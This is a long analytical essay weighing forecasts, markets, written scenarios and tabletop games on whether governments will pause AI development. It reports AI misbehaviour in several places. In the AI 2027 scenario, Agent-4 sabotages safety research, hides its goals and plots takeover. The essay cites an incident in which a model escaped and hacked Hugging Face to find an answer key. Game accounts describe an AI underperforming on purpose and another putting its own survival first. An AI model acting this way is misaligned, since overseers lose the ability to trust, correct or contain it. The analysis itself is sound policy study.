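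No market could settle this claim, because it has no deadline and nobody can observe how quickly AI would have spread without the law. Barnett was arguing against a pause. He wanted supporters of a short pause to consider that they might get a very long one, so he had some reason to make that danger look substantial.

He saw three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Germany, for example, suspended some nuclear power in 2011 for a planned three months and ended up phasing it out. Or regulators could become so strict that a ban was unnecessary, as with American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

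#### Do temporary restrictions stay?

Barnett named three moratoria that ended, on recombinant DNA research, gain-of-function research and some genetic screening. Three others have lasted, on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of human embryos' genes. He didn't present these as a random sample. But if about half of moratoria last, an overall chance of 10% requires a 20% chance that an AI moratorium begins, and an overall chance of 50% requires that one is certain to begin. The top of his range makes sense only if strict regulation often has the same effect without a moratorium.

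So far, restrictions on AI have been easy to end. A new president revoked the 2023 executive order after less than fifteen months. OpenAI's main pause lasted two weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government also lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, which could not be established from the price of a restored model alone.

Some government involvement continued after that order, however. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. In late June OpenAI announced that the government had asked it to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to allow time for safety evaluations. The Center for AI Safety expected this sort of involvement to become normal. It falls far short of what happened to the American nuclear industry, but Barnett's third route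 would probably begin with something like it. The halt in AI cryptography research is closer to his second route, since the NSA was considering permanent restrictions within weeks of asking companies to stop.

#### Would anyone dare to lift a pause?

Barnett thought governments would keep extending a pause because no company could prove that a new model was safe. A model might hide its intentions even under close inspection, and he doubted that researchers could rule this out within decades. Faster chips would also accumulate during the pause, so AI might improve very suddenly when it ended, and fear of that jump would give governments another reason to wait.

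The first of these arguments depends on governments demanding proof. When OpenAI decided for itself whether to resume training in 2026, it settled for better security and more monitoring. A government under pressure from industry could do the same. Nobody has tested the second argument, because no halt has lasted long enough for much unused computing power to build up.

His prediction about public demands has been more accurate. He expected calls for regulation to become more common and more demanding as AI improved. The Institute for Progress counted more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies among the signatories of the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI research. But they asked for the capacity to slow down, a milder request than the six-month halt in the 2023 letter.

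*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American states as trying a variety of approaches. It also found that states and countries disagree about definitions and which models to cover, and that such details have often obstructed legislation. This patchwork could slow AI companies down, but there is no sign yet that it will cause a ten-year delay.

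#### The falling cost of breaking a ban

Barnett also explained why a long pause would be hard to keep. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and one estimate from computer vision found that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. Taking 2.5 years for the first, training costs halve

1/2.5 + 1/0.75 ≈ 1.73 times a year,

or 17.3 times in a decade. A model that cost $1 billion to train at the start of a ten-year ban would then cost about $6,000 at the end.

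If the ban also stopped all progress in algorithms, the cost would fall only 16-fold, to about $63 million, and governments could still watch for anyone spending that much. A lasting ban therefore depends on whether governments can stop people from discovering and sharing better training methods. Barnett thought that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state. This was his main reason for opposing an indefinite pause, and it is also a reason to think one is less likely.

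### Replies from people who thought it unlikely

Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, wrote in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a global pause that achieved its supporters' goals would probably never happen. She expected researchers to move to countries outside the agreement or work for them remotely. As those countries caught up, member countries would face pressure to end the pause.

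One reader of Barnett's essay put the chance of a worldwide pause near zero. The reader reasoned that if ten powers must all agree and each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance of a pause is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Another reader objected that the decisions aren't independent, because every government would be looking at the same evidence about whether people can control AI.

The objection greatly changes the result. Suppose the evidence of danger has a 20% chance of becoming overwhelming, and each power would agree with 90% probability if it did and never otherwise. Each power then has an 18% chance of agreeing, slightly less than before, but the chance that all ten agree is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%. The underlying disagreement is about how governments would respond to frightening evidence, and multiplying separate chances leaves that out.

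*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports the second reader with a game-theoretic model in which self-interest alone makes a moratorium a country's best choice, once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other stakes. The paper gives no probability, but it argues that governments increasingly believe the harm would be large, and that the conditions for a moratorium may therefore be closer than most people assume. Its evidence includes the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in May 2024. But an institute costs little and doesn't require a country to give up anything, so the network shows that governments are worried, not that they would accept the losses a moratorium would bring.

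David Manheim changed his mind on two points during the 2023 debate, according to *Pause For Thought*. Gerald Monroe persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had believed, by pointing out that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite the dangers. Manheim still didn't think getting one would take a string of improbable events, because countries like to preserve the status quo. Barnett mostly persuaded him that restrictions, once in place, could delay advanced AI by a decade, but Manheim didn't accept that a policy would survive indefinitely after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant.

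Scott Alexander, who wrote that summary, expected a pause to end because governments "won't have the stomach" for the enforcement it would eventually need. He thought voters who dislike AI might support a ban until it affected their laptops and gaming computers. In an online model of AI timelines that predicted advanced AI in 2040, he found that even drastic limits on computing could only delay it to 2070. Alexander took this as a sign that any pause would be temporary. A 30-year delay would still easily meet Barnett's definition, since it is three times as long as he required. They disagreed more about whether governments would ever impose a pause than about how long one could last.

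#### Alexander's 15%

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gave a 15% chance that, if the United States decided it wanted a pause and approached China, the talks would produce a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He thought a delay would suit China because it was behind in AI, and its leaders had expressed some concern about the risks. But specialists in Washington had told him that China was a very difficult negotiating partner, and he expected the Trump administration to mishandle the talks somehow.

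Alexander's 15% estimate is conditional on a decision he thought ran against everything the administration stood for. If that decision had a one-in-five chance, his estimate would imply a 3% chance of a pause by this route. The estimate excludes scenarios in which a disaster had changed everyone's mind. He gave a 50% chance that a warning shot as frightening as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic would occur before AI became impossible to stop. The workshop's participants used a far weaker definition of a warning shot for their 80% estimate.

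In May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS. Neither side had proposed a pause, but Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the dialogue should set parameters, "just so there is some kind of international agreement".

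### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has been surveying the same panel about AI since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first impose a binding restriction on the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

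In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The range from 2028 to 2034 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, not the disagreement between experts. Across the panel's earlier questions, Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the variation. If the same holds here, many panelists gave dates well outside that range.

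If each date means the start of the year, the three forecasts imply average hazard rates of 0.18, 0.19 and 0.18 per year. In that case, the median expert expected about the same risk of a restriction every year, even though models would keep getting more capable. If the dates mean the end of the year, the rate starts at 0.11 and rises.

Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI already had dangerous capabilities. They thought the European Union might act first, under enforcement powers in Article 93 of its AI Act that were due to take effect that August. Panelists who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less reason to act when companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

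The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the June 12 order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, and said it would watch what happened with GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of that model after the government asked it to stagger the release. One of the three governments had therefore limited an initial release for safety reasons, but this may not have been a government restriction, because officials had asked and OpenAI had agreed.

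At a rate of 0.18 per year, the chance of a qualifying restriction between June 10 and the end of the month was about 1%. Two near misses in that time suggest that the median expert underestimated how soon the government would intervene in model releases. They are weaker evidence about when a qualifying restriction would occur, since it is possible that neither qualified, and the second fits the argument of the panelists who expected a later date.

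#### Restrictions before disasters

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If one happened, the panel thought there was an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, but the panel thought a government would probably restrict a release by 2030. A typical expert therefore expected governments to act before a disaster of that size, unlike the workshop's participants, who thought a warning shot would triple the chance of action.

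The experts also expected governments to act before AI reached human level. In the previous survey, from April and May 2026, they gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median date for it was 2050, two decades after the median date for a restriction. Blocking one release is a small step, and a government might take it over a single dangerous skill such as hacking.

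The meaning of these survey results depends on the exact question. The blogger titotal found in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an earlier report had presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. The institute corrected its report. The release question doesn't have this problem because the panelists were predicting a public event rather than one another's opinions.

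### Other surveys and AI forecasts

Only a few other surveys have produced a probability for a binding limit. In one, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd gave a 1% chance of a federal AI law before 2026. The question excluded executive orders, new agency regulations, and laws that only funded research or set up a study committee. A forecaster could therefore have given 1% and still expected the president to restrict AI before 2026.

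The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses from its members and partner institutions between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a median score of 29 out of 100 for how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, where 100 meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. The score measures the expected degree of coherence, not the probability of such rules, so someone certain of a moderately fragmented world could also answer 29.

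More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected an accident to have little effect. The most common view was that a binding multilateral agreement would start with a deal between the United States and China. Among respondents who rated their own knowledge, 73% claimed familiarity or deep expertise in international relations, but only 39% did in AI's technical development.

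Two studies used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked European experts to rate, from very unlikely to very likely, developments such as robust global AI governance through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade. Most of them expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next ten years, though they considered this very undesirable. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which legal measures would best reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their answers are not forecasts, because an expert could rate a measure very effective while expecting Congress never to pass it.

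For its *AI Roundtable Debate*, the software company Opper had six AI models discuss the chance of a global pause that no company or country would break. At least one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, changed its vote to 0–1% during the discussion. The prompt ruled out surveillance and authoritarian enforcement, so the models were estimating the chance that everyone on Earth would comply voluntarily, which almost any forecaster would put close to zero. The models also read one another's arguments, so their estimates were not independent. An automated trader on Manifold forecast a policy that a government might adopt, giving mandatory licensing a 15–18% chance.

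### Panels and markets compared

The table pairs the estimates above with the closest forecasts from Metaculus and the markets.

| Panel or analyst | Estimate | Closest forecast elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI Pathways, May 2023: US restricts computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | Before 2026: Metaculus 0.1% (December 2024), Manifold 2% (April 2025) |
| AI Pathways, May 2023: three large AI companies jointly promise restraint before 2027 | 50% | Before 2026: Metaculus 10% (probably 2025) |
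| AI Pathways, May 2023: US and China sign a treaty on transparency about training runs by 2030 | 16% | Both party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI by 2030: Metaculus 20% (October 2024), 16% (August 2025) |
| Alexander, 2026: US–China talks produce a good pause, if the US seeks one | 15% | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029: Metaculus 9% (June 2026) |
| Expert panel, June 2026: US, UK or EU restricts a model's release by 2030 | 50% | US AI safety law before 2027: Polymarket 9%, Kalshi 17% (June 2026) |

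Much of the gap in the first row comes from the dates. The workshop's 15% implies a hazard rate of 0.045 per year. At that rate, the probability of a restriction before 2026 would have been about 5% in December 2024 and 3% the following April. The Manifold price is close to what this rate implies. The Metaculus forecast is far below it, so its users had also become more skeptical than the workshop's participants, who met when the open letter was still news. The Future of Life Institute's involvement may also have raised the workshop's estimate, if it attracted experts who took the idea of restrictions more seriously than most people did.

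Both forecasts in the treaty row are 16%, but they cover different periods and events. The workshop's forecast covered more than six and a half years and the 2025 forecast less than four and a half, so the implied rate rose from 0.026 to 0.040 per year. A transparency treaty that two presidents signed but the Senate never approved would satisfy the workshop's question but not the later one. However, the later question accepts treaties about matters other than training runs. Metaculus users also gave 25% to such a treaty by 2035, down from 30% ten months earlier.

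Most of Metaculus's 9% must be for agreements weaker than the pause Alexander described. If every US–China agreement had to be a pause of that kind, the 9% and his 15% would together imply a 60% chance that the United States seeks one before 2029, which almost nobody believes. Metaculus users consider institutions easier to establish than limits. In an undated forecast, 86 of them gave a 35% chance to a new international AI safety organization with at least three G7 members before 2029 (Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*).

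Assuming a constant rate, the expert panel's 50% implies a probability of about 10% by the start of 2027, almost the same as Polymarket's price that June. The match is partly luck, because the two questions cover different events. The panel's question includes Britain, the European Union and orders by the executive branch, which should make a positive outcome more likely than if it covered only American statutes. Polymarket's contract, however, accepts laws against particular uses of AI.

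After the June order, Manifold hosted a closer match, a market on whether a government would restrict access to a company's models for security or safety reasons. Its rules covered both released and unreleased models. An order like the one against Fable 5 would count there but not on the expert panel's question. No record of the market's price survives.

Barnett's range is harder to compare with other forecasts because it has no deadline. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on January 1, 2028, according to the related markets listed on *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. That is consistent with Barnett's estimate, since he didn't say the restrictions would begin so soon. A better comparison is the 40% chance that Metaculus users gave to US restrictions on computing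 capacity before 2050. If such restrictions had a one-in-four chance of delaying advanced AI by more than ten years, they alone would account for the 10% at the bottom of his range. Even if they were certain to cause that delay, they would account for only 40%, which is short of the 50% at the top.

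## Written scenarios in which governments slow AI

The expert panel estimated when a government would first block a model's release, but not what would lead to it. Scenarios describe each step, but often leave out the odds. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about how AI might develop until 2030, and millions of people have read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it, and Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a narrative. The story splits into two endings when a committee votes on whether to slow down.

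### How the story reaches a vote

AI 2027 features two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help develop the next. In February 2027 China steals one of these models, which strengthens the feeling in Washington that the two countries are in an arms race. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its developers intended.

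The safety team has only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4. It does better on some safety research when the team adds random noise to the model, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Tools that read the model's internal activity suggest that copies of it are often thinking about deception and takeover when their tasks give them no reason to. The team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

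In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Congress passes no law, so the decision rests with this committee.

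The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so switching two votes changes the outcome. In a summary, the AI Futures Project points out that committee members would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

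### What the slowdown stops

After voting to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated older copies of the model and catch them contradicting one another. The experts conclude that Agent-4 was hiding research so that it could give its successor its own goals. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this finding, and then restarts an older model.

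Training continues throughout. The next model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, which makes it less capable. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so a month of the "slowdown" still contains about twenty months of ordinary progress in algorithms. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, in April 2028. In the race ending it does so in December 2027, so the vote delays superintelligence by about four months.

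The government contributes mainly by giving OpenBrain more computing power. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the most advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing capacity to it. The companies' leaders agree in return for positions in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing capacity rises from 20% to 50%. The United States also tightens export controls, requires location tracking on chips, and slows DeepCent by about a quarter through actual and threatened cyberattacks.

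China wants a mutual slowdown, and diplomats consider halting AI development, merging American and Chinese research, or creating an international inspectorate. The two governments do nothing, because neither wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply. In the race ending, China offers major concessions for a pause treaty and most Americans favor talks, but the US president refuses. The two governments do not agree to a halt in either ending before superintelligence exists.

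In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a "compute moratorium," in which both countries switch off their AI chips. Inspectors could easily verify the shutdown, but it would be extremely expensive, and each side would assume the other had hidden some chips. A hidden cluster with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. That might be tolerable for a while, but over many years the country that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

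The two countries reach a treaty in July 2028, after two superintelligent systems negotiate it. Both countries replace their chips with ones that run only AI that complies with the treaty. The treaty would probably satisfy Metaculus's question about a treaty that controls or monitors AI, if both countries ratified it in time.

Several of the other forecasting questions would not resolve Yes on the slowdown in this ending, so a trader who correctly forecast it could still bet No on most "AI pause" markets. OpenBrain never stops all training above a certain size, so its decision would not count as a company pause under Metaculus's wording. The order closing five companies' projects is extremely forceful, but it would not meet the criteria of Barnett's market because it sets no numerical limit on training runs.

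### How likely the authors thought a slowdown was

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped complete drafts and restarted many times, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to the website edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the race ending followed what seemed most plausible to them. They then wanted a more hopeful alternative, so they returned to the same fork and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control.

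The slowdown ending is therefore conditional on things going fairly well. Its authors evidently considered a race more likely, but a reader can't tell whether they would have given the slowdown a 40% chance or a 4% chance. Both votes are 6–4, so they don't indicate the odds. The authors thought slowing down was the better choice at the fork but did not endorse much of what follows, because they thought it made optimistic assumptions about aligning AI and succeeded partly through luck.

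Their later notes mostly changed the dates. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for AI that can replace the best human programmers. In November they noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, not their median. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that by late July 2026 his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The next president takes office in January 2029, so if the rest of the story held, Trump and his successor would be about equally likely to face the decision at the fork.

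In that interview, Kokotajlo also described a much longer slowdown than the one in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028, three months after the vote. Asked why companies couldn't just fix each problem as it appeared, he answered that the work would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year, and he wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough. He said a misaligned model might hide its goals until it was too late to correct them, and developers might have to restart several training runs with different designs.

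### A ten-year slowdown by agreement

On July 9, 2026, the same organization, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a slowdown of that length. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who did some of the writing but is not listed as an author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when that benefits them.

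After a series of alarming AI models, the US government concludes that it has lost control of the situation. In 2028 or 2029, the president proposes joint regulation to China. The authors find China's consent plausible because China shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

The two governments enforce the deal by controlling chips. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so governments can require them to supply only licensed data centers, which inspectors from the other country may audit. Sales records and the size of large data centers help the governments find chips already in use. The authors estimate that the governments would locate 98.5% of these chips, and calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade before its AI could start rapidly improving itself.

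The deal can safely last only for a limited time, because arms control treaties tend to break down and better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model. Kokotajlo also worries that the race would restart with far more computing power than before. He therefore wants the deal to require that data centers built after it began be destroyed if it collapses. In the 2023 debate, Barnett argued that the same buildup of computing power might make governments too afraid to ever end a pause.

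Semafor called the proposal a temporary pause in frontier research, while Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its call for a "verified slowdown". Both descriptions fit part of the scenario. In the early 2030s, the governments jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the middle of the decade they stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and hold it there while researchers work on alignment. The economy still grows by about 85% in a single year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The deal might not satisfy Kendiukhov's Manifold market, which requires limits clearly meant to prevent AGI, because this limit would allow AGI.

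The authors put the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. With such a deal, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the deal happens without total catastrophe. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 5% chance to a US–China treaty limiting AGI by 2030, which matches the bottom of the 5–20% range. However, the Plan A forecast doesn't have that deadline, and nobody has written rules for what would count as "something like" Plan A.

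The top of the 5–20% range looks more optimistic than Alexander's 15%, which assumed that the United States had already decided to seek a deal but excluded cases in which a disaster had changed everyone's mind. The range may also be out of date, because Lawfare announced a separate interview in which Kokotajlo would explain why he had already changed his estimate of the plan's chances. Lawfare didn't say whether he had raised or lowered it.

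Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the main argument in *AI 2027* against slowing down, that DeepCent would take the lead, is weaker than OpenBrain's executives believed. A slowdown could then begin without China's agreement, which would make it more likely than one that needs both governments from the start.

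The scenario also outlines alternatives, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists as sabotaging China, using some of the American lead to work on safety, racing at full speed, and halting indefinitely. The slowdown in *AI 2027* combines the first two. An indefinite halt is closest to what people usually mean by a moratorium, but the team prefers to let AI advance under a ceiling until the mid-2030s and pause it only then.

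### Slower progress without an order

Other scenarios describe AI progress slowing without a government order. In the "Plateau" scenario from *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, developers run short of useful training data and models still fail at basic reasoning. Geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty make investors cautious, and they stop funding ever-larger training facilities. By 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally.

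Forecasts of AI progress can mislead anyone who uses them to infer the chance of a pause. A forecaster might expect AI to slow sharply by 2027 and still give almost no chance to a deliberate slowdown. A stall could even make a pause less likely, because fewer people would fear the technology and governments would have less reason to slow it.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from 2026, rates its scenarios on six scales, including cooperation. In one scenario, capability and job losses are high, but cooperation and security are weak because developers are racing and neglecting safety. The report also predicts that AI will become more useful even if progress slows significantly, as companies find new ways to build existing models into products. A government that stopped frontier training would therefore not immediately stop AI from changing the economy.

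### The conditions in the scenarios and the summer of 2026

Both of the AI Futures Project's deliberate slowdowns follow a scare, as does the treaty in the 2023 workshop's "The Pause Perdures". The scare in July 2026 was more concrete than the leaked memo in *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an OpenAI model escaped through previously unknown software flaws and hacked Hugging Face while looking for an answer key. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has only suspicious test results and has to guess what Agent-4 might do.

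The response in 2026 was nevertheless weaker. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks. Governments may need a frightening incident before they impose a slowdown, but this incident was not enough to make them do so within weeks.

In *AI 2027*, the US government gains influence over the leading company by renegotiating a contract. The real government showed it could act even faster in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users three days after a release. That order restricted access to finished models, though, and the government's general policy remained mostly voluntary. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that two executive actions that summer took a voluntary approach focused on security and adoption. In the scenario, European Union leaders demand a pause, but the real EU postponed its AI Act's obligations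 for high-risk systems by 16 months.

The slowdown in *AI 2027* also depends on one company being clearly ahead. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, so a committee attached to it can slow the American frontier. Nolan reported that the July 2026 letter on pacing AI had signatories from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI had both halted some training because they were worried about models they had built. A committee inside one of these companies would have left the others free to continue. *AI 2040* addresses this problem through control of the chip supply, which is more concentrated than AI development.

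The deal with China is the condition furthest from being met. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China is the country that wants a mutual slowdown but never gets one. In 2026, however, the prominent proposals came from American companies and their employees. Some statements from China were encouraging, including one in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) about ensuring that humanity can "press the stop button at critical moments". But Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) described China's public position as leaning toward openness rather than restraint.

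Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download and modify. A government that stops the next training run still can't recall every copy of a published model. China has also tried to build its own standards and international institutions while taking part in United Nations discussions. The dialogue the two countries agreed to in May at least gives them somewhere to discuss a slowdown.

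Several scenarios include the same conditions, but this is fairly weak evidence that those conditions are necessary, because authors who read and advise one another may overlook the same routes to a slowdown. One team wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. CFG built its scenarios with an independent group of experts, but also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

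### What a detailed path can establish

Writing a scenario can show that a sequence of events makes sense, or reveal a step that doesn't. When Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to write a US–China agreement into the slowdown ending, they had several ways to verify compliance but no convincing reason for either government to trust those methods. The attempt showed that the obstacle was political rather than technical, which a forecast of 5% alone would not have revealed.

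One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies. Voters dislike those companies, and presidential candidates in the story compete to propose increasingly dramatic measures, so the commenter thought a takeover would be an obvious winner. The commenter also doubted that most politicians would see AI and China as one issue by 2028. If they don't, the president in the story has no reason to begin with a call to Beijing.

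A scenario can't establish how often such a sequence of events would occur. If nine of the next ten published scenarios contained a slowdown, that would be very little evidence of how likely one is, since the count would mostly reflect their authors' interests.

People also often judge a detailed story more likely than a plain event that the story includes, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. For example, "a leaked memo leads a committee to slow AI" can sound more likely than "a committee slows AI" because the memo supplies a reason. But the first can't be more likely, since the second happens whenever the first does.

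Suppose a reader of *AI 2027* accepts that a misaligned model exists and gives a 70% chance that researchers notice. If they do, there is a 60% chance that someone leaks the evidence. After a leak, there is a 50% chance that officials gain a vote inside the company, and then a 40% chance that the committee slows down. These numbers are invented, and none looks especially low, but the whole path has a probability of

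0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8.4%.

The 8.4% figure understates the chance of a slowdown, because the company might disclose the evidence itself, as OpenAI did in 2026. If there is a 50% chance of that when nobody leaks, and the probabilities of the later steps are unchanged, the total rises to 11.2%. A detailed scenario can therefore lead readers to overestimate the path it describes and forget the alternatives.

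The AI Futures Project acknowledges that *AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures, and compares forecasting AI's future to predicting how a third world war would go. It argues that a detailed scenario is still useful, just as the US military finds it valuable to game out a war over Taiwan even though no single version will come true. Working through a concrete case made the team notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They also explored other branches while writing and offered prizes for rival scenarios.

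TheZvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post on *AI 2040*, that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely. This is a good reason to include surprises, but it doesn't make any particular surprise more likely. A reasonable starting point for a probability is therefore the 5–20% that *AI 2040*'s authors give for "Plan A (or something like it)", which at least includes agreements reached by routes the scenario doesn't describe.

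## Tabletop exercises in which players can slow AI

A tabletop exercise is a role-played simulation in which different people decide what each government and company does, whereas in a written scenario the writers decide for all of them. A player can therefore turn down an offer that a writer would have had the character accept. Kokotajlo and colleagues used such exercises in writing *AI 2027*, and other organizations have run many more, some with serving officials.

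### How an exercise runs

A facilitator describes the state of the world and assigns roles. The players bargain, openly or in private, and announce what they will do. The facilitator then decides what happens as a result, moves the game's calendar forward and begins the next round.

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI. It typically has four teams, some playing governments, such as the United States and China, and others companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, said his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work".

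In the AI Futures Project's exercise, someone also plays the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes how Steven Adler played that role at a table of about a dozen people. Others played the president and chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

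The other players may not know the result of that roll. In one game, according to a secondhand account, the American side's AI was well-meaning, but whenever its teammates tried to get more out of it, it declared that it was deliberately underperforming. The teammates were horrified because they assumed it was misaligned. The person playing the AI explained afterward that it had been ensuring a smooth transition.

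RAND, an American research organization, uses a shorter format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The game has two turns, and all the players are on the same side. They can recommend a halt or an approach to Beijing, but nobody plays China, so they don't learn whether it would agree.

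In games with several sides, a company's player can stop training, and governments can negotiate a joint halt, impose one, or use force. In one AI Futures game, missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because each month's output was now a larger share of what remained. In another game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they slowed development themselves by refusing to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. People who wrote forecasting questions about a pause don't seem to have considered this possibility.

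### A president tries to stop training

*Beyond human control* (2025), a TIME article, describes an Intelligence Rising game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back China's AI. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

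A halt to a country's own training is harder to judge. In an invented round with a setting like that of the AI Futures exercise, it is the summer of 2027, and the leading American company has an AI that does most of its research. The player acting as the AI has rolled a misaligned character. The player acting as the president knows only that some of the company's safety staff are worried.

The president orders American companies to stop all training runs above a numerical limit for three months, the length of the round, and offers China a matching halt. The company's player agrees in public, then privately tells the facilitator that the company will keep improving its current model with runs just below the limit. China's player will accept if the United States lifts its chip export controls, but passes the facilitator a note saying that a military laboratory will carry on regardless. The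 president refuses to lift the controls. Time runs out, and each side blames the other for the failed talks.

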